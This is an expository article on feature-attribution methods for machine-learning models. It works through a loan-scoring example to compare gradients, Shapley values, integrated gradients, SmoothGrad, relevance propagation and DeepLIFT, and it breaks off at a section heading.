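# Causal contribution and sensitivity in feature attribution for machine learning

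## What a feature attribution is, and the questions it may answer

A feature attribution is a set of scores describing the part that each input of a machine-learning model played in one prediction. For example, a bank might use a model that turns inputs such as a loan applicant's income, age and time in their present job into one number, and lend if that number is high enough. An attribution gives each of those inputs a score for a particular applicant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes uses ranging from debugging a network to showing a doctor which part of a medical image led to a prediction.

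The "part" a feature plays in a prediction can mean several things. Income might matter because a slightly higher income would raise the score, because income accounts for most of the applicant's points, or because people with high incomes tend to repay. Methods that start from different meanings give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that the methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

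### Model, input, baseline, score

The trained model is a function f of n features, x1, x2, ..., xn. The list of one applicant's feature values is x, and the output f(x) is a single number. If the model is a classifier, f(x) is the score of one class, as in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). An attribution for x is a list of n numbers, one per feature.

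Most attributions also need a baseline x′, a second input to compare x with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan include the baseline in their definition of an attribution because people who blame a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. For an image network, they use an entirely black image. A loan applicant has no equally obvious baseline, which could be an average applicant or an empty file. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that, for someone the bank has refused, it may help to choose a baseline with the same age and other unchangeable features, so that the explanation involves only things the applicant can change, such as a missing high school diploma. Without a baseline, the task has no definite answer even for a very simple model, as *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues from applications in the geosciences.

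Given a baseline x′, one can require the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the actual output minus the baseline output. This requirement is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory.

### One prediction, three sets of scores

Suppose the bank's model is

f = 3·x1 + x1·x2

where x1 is income in tens of thousands of dollars and x2 is years in the present job. Income earns three points per unit by itself, plus one more point per unit for every year in the job. Years in the job earn nothing without income. The applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, for a score of 3 + 2 = 5. The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0, so there are five points to explain.

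One way to score the features is by slope. If income rises from 1 to 1.01 while the years stay at 2, the output rises from 5 to 5.05, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in income is 5. The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is the value this ratio approaches as the change in x1 shrinks towards zero with the other inputs held fixed. Here it equals 3 + x2, which is 5 for this applicant. The partial derivative with respect to x2 is x1, which is 1, so the slopes are (5, 1). These slopes are specific to this applicant, because the product term makes the slope for income depend on the years in the job.

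Another way is to remove one feature at a time, by resetting it to its baseline value, and record how far the output drops. Without income the score is f(0, 2) = 0, a drop of 5. Without the years in the job it is f(1, 0) = 3, a drop of 2. The removal effects (5, 2) sum to 7, although the applicant's score is only 5. The surplus comes from the product term x1·x2, which is worth 2 points and vanishes when either feature is removed, so both features get full credit for it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides on game theory by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a team that earns 1 if every member takes part and 0 otherwise. Removing any member lowers the earnings by 1, but the team has only 1 to divide among all its members.

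The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It divides the surplus by switching the features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, and averaging what each feature adds over every possible order. If income is switched first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and the years then raise it to 5. If the years are switched first, they add nothing, and income then adds all 5. Income therefore gets 4, the average of 3 and 5, and the years get 1, the average of 2 and 0.

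| Score | Income (x1) | Years in job (x2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | no common unit |
| Drop when the feature alone goes | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Adding the slopes together isn't meaningful because of their units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. If we record income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands and rewrite f to match, the slope for income falls from 5 to 0.5. Years in the job now has the larger slope, even though the bank's decisions don't change. The other two rows of the table also stay the same.

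Even in a linear model, a feature's attribution could be its weight or its weight times its value. Both are natural attributions according to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025). In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions to the final capital are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first contributes more.

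Trained networks show the same gap. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos, and then scored its inputs by several methods. The correlation between plain slopes and scores from methods that in effect multiply a slope by the input's value was about zero (−0.08 to 0.02). When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, it reached 0.35 at most. This is partly because two of the system's three variables swing between positive and negative, and a negative value flips the sign of any slope it multiplies. Still, anyone who read one kind of score as the other would often get the direction of an input's influence wrong.

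### The Shapley formula and its axioms

For more than two features it helps to have a general formula. Let v(S) be the output assigned to a set S of features when only those features count as present. In the loan example v(S) is the output of f with the features in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline, so v of the empty set is 0, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 5. The Shapley value of feature i is

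φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features each weight is ½, so income gets ½·3 + ½·5 = 4, as before.

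Shapley's reason for this formula was a proof that no other satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all the features together, less the value of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two simpler value functions, a feature's score is the sum of its scores under each.

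(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three, because its version of efficiency already takes care of features that add nothing.)

The loan example shows why the conditions allow only one attribution. We can split v into a piece worth three points that requires only income and a piece worth two points that requires both features. By the dummy condition, years in the job gets none of the three points, so by efficiency income gets all of them. The two features are interchangeable in the second piece, so symmetry and efficiency together give them one point each. By linearity, we can add the attributions for the two pieces, which gives income 4 points and years in the job 1. The general proof also splits any v into pieces, each of which requires all the features in some set and no other features.

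The theorem does not determine v. A model comes with a function f, and someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi count several definitions in the literature, all of which lead to a "Shapley value", though some give very different scores. In their view, the uniqueness result therefore doesn't support any one method over the others. That seems right, because the four conditions constrain how v is divided among the features but not the choice of v.

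### Setting a value and observing a value

All the calculations so far set inputs of f by hand. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a notation for setting variables in this way, which also covers actions in the world outside a model. *An Introduction to Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2009) describes a system with one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes. For example, the severity of a symptom might equal a multiple of the severity of a disease, plus other factors. We can rearrange this equation to solve for the disease, but it still means that the disease causes the symptom, not the reverse.

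The do-operator, written do(X = x0), stands for an intervention that holds X at the value x0. To compute its effect, replace the equation for X with the constant x0 and leave every other equation alone. Suppose a disease causes a symptom. A drug that suppresses only the symptom leaves the equation for the disease unchanged, so the disease continues, whereas a cure for the disease also eases the symptom, because the equation for the symptom still depends on the disease. A doctor who merely observes the symptom, by contrast, has good reason to suspect the disease, because the two occur together in the data. Pearl points out that no amount of data alone can show which of the two would respond to treatment of the other. Finding that out requires an assumption about causes or an experiment.

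We can apply this to the loan applicant by assuming that pay in this line of work depends on length of service, with x1 = 0.5·x2. The applicant's values of x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 fit this equation.

If a bank employee changes the years in the file from 2 to 3 and leaves income at 1, the score becomes 3 + 3 = 6, one point more than the original. This is a model-input intervention. If the applicant actually stays another year, income also rises to 1.5 and the score becomes 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, four points more than the original. This is a real-world intervention.

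Setting income to 1.5 and observing an income of 1.5 lead to different scores. If an employer grants an early raise to 1.5, the years in the job stay at 2, and the score is 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. A bank employee who only learns that another applicant earns 1.5 can infer that the applicant has been in the job for three years, and so expects a score of 9.

Anyone who can run f can carry out a model-input intervention, because nothing in f ties one input to another. A real-world intervention also requires knowing how the features cause each other. Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking attributions for real-world causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

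### The word "sensitivity"

From here on, sensitivity means the slope, or how fast the output changes as a feature changes. It is usually the partial derivative at the input in question. Higgs and colleagues use the word this way, and match the slope to "adjoint sensitivity", which weather forecasters use to trace a forecast back to its initial conditions. The word has at least three other uses in the literature.

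Several axioms are called sensitivity. Sensitivity(a), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Sensitivity(b) requires a zero score for a variable on which the function does not depend. Confusingly, a slope can violate Sensitivity(a), because the output may have risen since the baseline and then levelled off, leaving a slope of zero. Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when all n are removed together. In the loan example, Sensitivity-1 requires the scores (5, 2), while Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 5, so no scores can satisfy both.

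In statistics, the sensitivity of a test is its true-positive rate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses "sensitivity" in this sense, to mean the probability that someone working from an attribution detects a behaviour when the model has it.

In uncertainty analysis, a sensitivity analysis divides the variance of an output among uncertain inputs. The best-known measures are the Sobol' indices, and Sundararajan and Najmi mention work by the statistician Art Owen that applies the Shapley value to the same problem. These measures describe a function over a whole range of inputs, whereas an attribution describes one prediction.

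### Six views of what a score should measure

Statisticians use the word estimand for the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) brings the term to the study of neural networks. Two attribution methods can both be free of error and still disagree because they have different estimands. *Null importance* (2026) draws a similar line between functional, statistical, risk-based and causal notions of importance, according to what ought to stay the same when a feature changes or disappears. Six views recur in the work on attribution:

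- A score is a slope, the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves slightly from its present value.
- A score is a share of the change from a baseline, as with the Shapley values above or with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a feature's slope along the straight line from baseline to input.
- A score is the effect of setting a model input by hand while the other inputs keep their values.
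- A score is the information a feature carries, meaning how far knowledge of its value shifts the output one would expect, given how the features go together in the data.
- A score is an effect in the world, which includes whatever the feature does to the output by changing other features, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) accordingly requires attributions to follow causal effects and to disregard mere correlation among features.
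- A score is the strength of a feature's association with the target, the real outcome that the model tries to predict, such as whether borrowers repay.

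## Importance as sensitivity: how fast the output changes

The slopes of all the features at an input x form the gradient of f at x. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that feature moved slightly from its present value and the others stayed fixed. For small changes to several features at once, we can estimate the change in output by multiplying each slope by its feature's change and adding the results. The loan applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 has slopes of 5 for income and 1 for years in the job. Raising income by 0.01 and years by 0.02 should add 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 to the score, and the exact increase is 0.0702.

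Calculating these slopes doesn't require a baseline, so two people with the same model and the same applicant will get the same slopes without having to agree on whether to compare the applicant with an average one or with an empty file. The slopes also depend only on the function the model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues, who reject the gradient on other grounds, note that two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradient, even if their internal structures differ, and that some rival methods lack this property.

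The gradient also takes little compute. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find the slope for every weight. The same procedure finds the slopes for all the inputs in a single pass, even if there are thousands. Removing features one at a time requires running the model again for each feature, which can take hours for one image, according to Ancona and colleagues.

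### From molecules to saliency maps

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. Most methods of the time ranked features once for a whole dataset, which can hide differences between cases. The paper's main test used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes DNA mutations. The researchers trained it on 2,000 compounds, described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others.

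Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations and that five others protect against them. When the researchers ranked all 142 substructures by average slope, nine of the ten harmful ones came near the top, and the five protective ones had an average rank of 138. The tenth harmful one was rare in the data. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had positive slopes in most compounds but slopes just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, and steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides. This is good evidence that slopes can recover real chemistry from a model. However, a molecule can't gain a fraction of an epoxide group, so the slope serves as a proxy for the effect of adding a whole one.

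Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each slope, kept the largest value across the three colour channels, and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. The bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most.

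They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, which didn't include the objects' locations. So the gradient carries information about location, but the competition didn't test whether the bright pixels account for the score.

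### What SmoothGrad adds

Saliency maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that this noise comes from slopes that fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. When they gradually changed one image into another that looks identical to a human, the network classified every image on the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably.

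A gradient can be correct at every point and still be a poor guide to the effect of all but very small changes in the input. Let f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000·x). The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so for most purposes f has a slope of 1. But its exact slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000·x), which swings between −9 and 11 as x moves by about 0.003. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a change in x only when that change is a small fraction of 0.003.

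SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the gradients. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough to bring the average slope very close to 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. A cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides.

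Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, worked out what the average converges to. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and a is a random noisy copy of x, the expected score of feature i is

cov(f(a), ai) / σ²

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the output and the feature rise and fall together. This is also the coefficient that feature i gets if we fit the best linear model to the outputs for the noisy copies. A version of LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to it near x, gives the same scores. SmoothGrad is therefore still a measure of sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

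Agarwal and colleagues also proved that nearby inputs get similar scores. The scores differ by at most the distance between the inputs times the largest slope, divided by 2σ, so more noise gives steadier scores. But the user has to choose σ, and too much noise takes the copies outside the set of possible images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range copies add their own noise to nearly every SmoothGrad map. The proportion of this noise reached about 12.6% in one experiment.

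### Units, and a baseline that nobody mentioned

A slope depends on the units of its feature, as the loan example showed, so slopes are hard to compare between features with different units, such as income and years in a job. Pixels all share one scale, so their slopes can be ranked directly. A common remedy is to measure each feature in standard deviations, as Baehrens and colleagues did. Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 2 units of $10,000, and their years in the job have a standard deviation of 10. The slopes of 5 and 1 then both become 10 points per standard deviation, so the two features tie. The ranking now depends on who else applies for loans, as well as on the model and the applicant.

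We have to multiply a slope by a change in the feature to get units of output. For this reason, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends judging slopes separately from scores in units of output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates the difference with a regression problem whose effects are known. The gradient gave each of three features with linear effects a score of about 1, whether the feature's value was large or small. That is the right slope, but it doesn't measure how much the feature added to a given prediction.

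Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, illustrate the difference with the function

f = sin(x1) + cos(x2)

at the point (0, 0), where the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The slopes are cos(0) = 1 for x1 and −sin(0) = 0 for x2. If we look at the terms instead, x1 supplies 0 and x2 supplies 1. The slopes put all the importance on x1 and the terms put it all on x2. Both are correct. Moving x1 from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1, while moving x2 by the same amount changes it by only −0.005. On the other hand, the whole output of 1 does come from the cosine.

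The second reading depends on a baseline, which isn't given in the example. To credit x2 with 1 point, we have to compare the input with a baseline where both terms are zero, such as (0, π/2). With a baseline of (0, π), where the cosine is −1, x2 would get 2 points. With (0, 0), there would be no difference to explain, because the baseline would be the input itself. The slopes at the input are (1, 0) whichever baseline we choose.

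### The saturation objection

The best-known objection to the gradient concerns features whose effect has levelled off. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider the function

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which equals x as long as x is below 1, and stays at 1 from there on. If x moves from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. There is only one feature, so it must account for the entire rise. But the slope at x = 2 is zero.

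Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to support their axiom Sensitivity(a), which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. The gradient violates this axiom. They add that, in practice, gradients highlight irrelevant parts of images.

Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed zero slopes in 2009. They describe a group of data points that lies between two groups of the opposite class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle group, so the slope there is zero even though a move in either direction would lower the probability. They suggest looking at the second derivative, which shows that the feature matters but not which way to move it. This would work for cos(x2) at its peak, x2 = 0, but not for the saturated function at x = 2, where the output is completely flat and every derivative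 is zero. For flat regions, they suggest taking the slopes of a smoothed approximation to the classifier, which can help at points not too far from the border between classes.

SmoothGrad, which also smooths the function, recovers only a little of the effect at x = 2. Its expected score there is the probability that the noise moves x below 1. That probability is about 0.02 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 0.16 when the standard deviation is 1.

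The outputs of real networks also level off. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) brightened a black image step by step into a photograph and recorded the score of the predicted class. In one example, the score rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the brightening, and this stretch determined the network's prediction. The slopes from the flatter stretch that followed, which ends at the photograph itself, gave much poorer explanations.

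A defender of the gradient can reply that zero is the correct answer at x = 2. If x moves to 1.9 or 2.1, the output stays at 1, as a slope of zero implies. Gradients provably succeed on sufficiently small changes, which is what some tasks require. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations to an image that make a network misclassify it. On this view, Sensitivity(a) is a reasonable requirement for a measure of contribution, but it refers to a baseline, and the gradient does not involve one.

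The reply works, but we can't tell from a zero slope whether the model ignores a feature or has already responded to it fully. The constant function f = 1, for example, also has a slope of zero at x = 2. Anyone who reads a saliency map as a list of the evidence the network used will miss any evidence strong enough to saturate the network's output.

### A benchmark with a known answer

For most networks, nobody knows the correct attribution, so it is hard to tell a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a strange model. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore built a task whose rules determine the correct contributions. Each 65 × 65 pixel image contains a random number of non-overlapping square and circular frames, with random sizes and positions. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. The network classifies each image by whether the square or the circular frames cover more pixels.

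Compared with a blank image, each pixel of a square frame counts as one point for "squares" and each pixel of a circular frame counts as one point against. The researchers trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images, on 450,000 examples and tested it on 50,000 more, where it was right slightly more than 99% of the time. They used such a large training set so that the network would learn nearly the true rule. Otherwise, a mismatch with the known answer might come from the network's errors.

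The table gives the approximate correlation between each method's scores and the known answer in individual test images. Deep SHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the input, using one of several rules.

| Method | What it estimates | Correlation with the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity | none given |
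| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity | none given |
| Slope times input | Contribution | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | Contribution | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, mixed rules | Contribution | 0.8–0.9 |
| Relevance propagation, positive evidence only | Contribution | 0.1–0.2 |

The last method did badly because it gave every frame the same sign, so it did not distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. The methods also ranked in this order across many images, with the mixed rules best and the positive-only rule worst.

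Mamalakis and colleagues gave no correlation for the gradient and SmoothGrad because the known answer consists of contributions, and slopes are "not directly comparable" with those. The gradient maps were noisy but looked sensible. In an image where the squares won, most slopes were positive on the squares and negative on the circle, and they vanished away from the frames. SmoothGrad's maps were quite different, with mostly negative slopes in that image and mostly positive ones in another where the circle won. The noise that SmoothGrad adds probably caused this. Its standard deviation was 1 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which is five to ten times what Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

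A further experiment favours the gradient. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames had the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. This only moved the zero point, as switching from kelvin to degrees Celsius does. The slopes didn't change, but slope times input now gave zero to the body of every frame because the input there was 0.

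The gradient did worse on a network that was almost twice as deep and counted bands of water vapour in climate simulations. The gradient's maps were too noisy to interpret, as were those of SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to "gradient shattering", in which gradients in very deep networks resemble random noise.

The frames benchmark can't show whether a network's slopes are right, because its pixels are always 0 or 1 and the task doesn't define the correct output for values in between. Higgs and colleagues could check this for the Lorenz-63 system, because its equations determine how fast the future state changes with the present one. Their network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Yet its slopes could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best, so an accurate model's gradient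 shows how the model responds to its inputs, but not necessarily how the real system responds.

### From one point to a whole range

A slope measures a feature's effect at one point, so it can miss its effect elsewhere. To compute Sobol' indices, we instead vary every feature at random over its range and divide up the resulting variance of the output. A feature's first-order index is the fraction of this variance that disappears, on average, once we fix the feature's value (*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, 2022).

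If f = x1 + 2·x2 and the two features are independent with the same variance s², the output has variance s² + 4s² = 5s², because doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. Fixing x1 removes s², so its index is 1/5, and fixing x2 removes 4s², so its index is 4/5. The slopes are 1 and 2 everywhere, but the indices are in the ratio 1 to 4 because variance scales with the square of the slope. The indices also depend on how widely each feature varies. If x1 had four times the variance of x2, each index would be 1/2, although the slopes would be the same. Since the indices are fractions of the output's variance, they have no units and don't change when a feature's units do.

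For sin(x1) + cos(x2), the slopes at (0, 0) gave x2 no importance, but if both features vary evenly over a full cycle, each has an index of 1/2. Saturation is also less of a problem. If x varies from 0 to 2, it accounts for all the variance of 1 − ReLU(1 − x). But if x varies only from 1 to 3, the output is constant and there is no variance to explain. The result therefore depends on the chosen range, much as a contribution depends on the chosen baseline.

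First-order indices can miss features that act only in combination. If f = x1·x2, for example, and the features are independent and average zero, fixing either one at any value leaves the expected output at zero, so both have a first-order index of 0. The total index also counts these combined effects. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know every feature except the one in question. Here it is 1 for each feature, because knowing only the other one explains none of the variance. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* treats a feature as non-influential only if its total index is close to zero. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) applies the same test to neural networks that classify images.

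*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) lists Sobol' indices among the methods that require independent inputs. If x1 and x2 in the sum above had a correlation of 0.5, the output's variance would be 7s² instead of 5s², and the extra 2s² would come from the two features varying together, so it would belong to neither alone. Income and years in a job are likely to be correlated in this way. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) describes growing interest in alternatives for correlated features, including one based on the Shapley value and a derivative-based one that averages the square of a feature's slope over the whole range.

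## Importance as a share of the change from a baseline

A slope shows how a little more income would change a loan applicant's score, but not how much each feature contributed to the current score. To measure those contributions, we can divide the whole difference between the actual output and the baseline output, f(x) − f(x′), among the features.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of the definition of the attribution problem, because the task is to share out the entire difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data, where the size of the output matters. If such a model charges one customer $300 more than a reference customer, scores that add up to $250 leave $50 unexplained. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution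 Method*, completeness also gives each individual score a meaning. A score of 4 means the feature raised the output by 4 relative to the baseline, and a score of −4 means it lowered the output by 4.

Many splits satisfy completeness. The loan applicant's 5 points could be divided between income and years in the job as (4, 1), (5, 0) or even (100, −95). The methods below differ in how they choose one split.

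### Integrated gradients, step by step

For a small change in the input, the slope times the change is an accurate estimate of the effect on the output. Integrated gradients therefore moves from the baseline to the input in many small steps, and at each step credits each feature with its slope times its change.

In the loan example, f = 3·x1 + x1·x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant is at (1, 2). On a straight line between them, a fraction t of the way along, income is t and years in the job are 2t. The slopes at that point are 3 + 2t for income and t for years. If t grows by a small amount dt, income grows by dt and years grow by 2·dt, so income earns (3 + 2t)·dt and years earn 2t·dt. Adding up the steps from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

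income: ∫ (3 + 2t) dt = 3 + 1 = 4

years in job: ∫ 2t dt = 1

The general formula for feature i is

IG(i) = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. In words, a feature's score is its total change times its average slope along the line. Income changes by 1 with an average slope of 4, and years change by 2 with an average slope of ½.

Completeness follows from the construction because the features' credits within each tiny step add up to the change in the output, and the changes over all the steps add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method also gives the input full credit for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 and zero for the second half, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1.

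The argument works only if the slopes exist almost everywhere on the line, which is a stronger condition than Sundararajan and colleagues stated. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) give the example of max(x1, x2), which has no partial derivatives where x1 = x2, and therefore none anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They proved completeness for functions of limited steepness, provided the path doesn't run along a kink like this one.

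A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. They also used the scores to find a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The network's design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it couldn't distinguish these atoms.

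### Baseline Shapley

Baseline Shapley is Sundararajan and Najmi's name for the Shapley value of the function

v(S) = f(actual values for the features in S, baseline values for the rest)

This is the calculation that gave the loan applicant 4 points for income and 1 for years, the same as integrated gradients.

Each order of switching features on also traces a path from the baseline to the input. With income first, the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 2), along two edges of a rectangle, while integrated gradients uses the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi relate the Shapley value to integrated gradients by cutting each feature's change into many equal pieces and treating each piece as a separate feature. A random order then traces a staircase of small steps, which is increasingly likely to stay close to the diagonal as the pieces shrink. For a smooth function, the Shapley value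 of the pieces approaches integrated gradients.

Baseline Shapley needs only the model's outputs, so it works for decision trees, where integrated gradients doesn't apply. But it takes a lot of computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The two methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker copies of a photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley uses patchworks of photograph and black pixels, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

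### Dividing the output layer by layer

A network computes its output in layers, and some methods divide the output in layers too. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x) as the total "relevance". Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, so that the total stays the same in every layer and the input scores add up to f(x). In their basic rule, if neuron i has activation a(i) and a connection of weight w(i, k) to neuron k, it receives

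R(k) · a(i)·w(i, k) / Σ a(h)·w(h, k)

where R(k) is the relevance of neuron k and the sum runs over all the neurons h that feed k. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The rule needs a fix for cases where the inputs cancel to zero, and a common one adds a small number to the denominator, at the cost of losing a little relevance.

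A division that keeps the total constant isn't necessarily sensible, as Bach and colleagues stress. Suppose two features contribute terms of 3 and −1 to an output of 2. A rule that divides the output in proportion to the terms' absolute sizes gives them 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second feature counts as evidence in favour even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues therefore define relevance propagation as a set of constraints, which many algorithms can satisfy.

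The method implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that the original rules amount to slope times input, up to a scaling factor, which implicitly measures changes from that baseline. Their method, DeepLIFT, lets the user choose the reference. It runs the network on the reference and the actual input and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in output among the inputs.

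For a weighted sum, DeepLIFT credits each input with its weight times its change from the baseline. For a function with a single input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives the average slope between the baseline and the actual input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, much as backpropagation does with ordinary slopes, so it needs only one backward pass.

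But ratios over long steps don't combine as slopes do. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks as an example:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B have the same output for every input, and it rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1). In network A, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, with x1 adding 3 and x2 subtracting 1. The outer ReLU halves this rise, so the Rescale rule halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the quantity inside rises from 0 to 1, with x1 adding 2 and x2 subtracting 1, and the outer ReLU leaves these contributions unchanged. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley each give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Training could produce either network by chance, so the Rescale rule's differing contributions are a weakness in a method meant to explain the function and not the wiring.

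Shrikumar and colleagues found another weakness of the Rescale rule. If a network computes min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), with zero as the reference, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative changes that reach a neuron. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the positive part's share as its average effect before and after the negative part is added, which makes the rule a small Shapley calculation inside each neuron. For min(3, 1), RevealCancel gives each input ½.

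### Which axioms lead to a path

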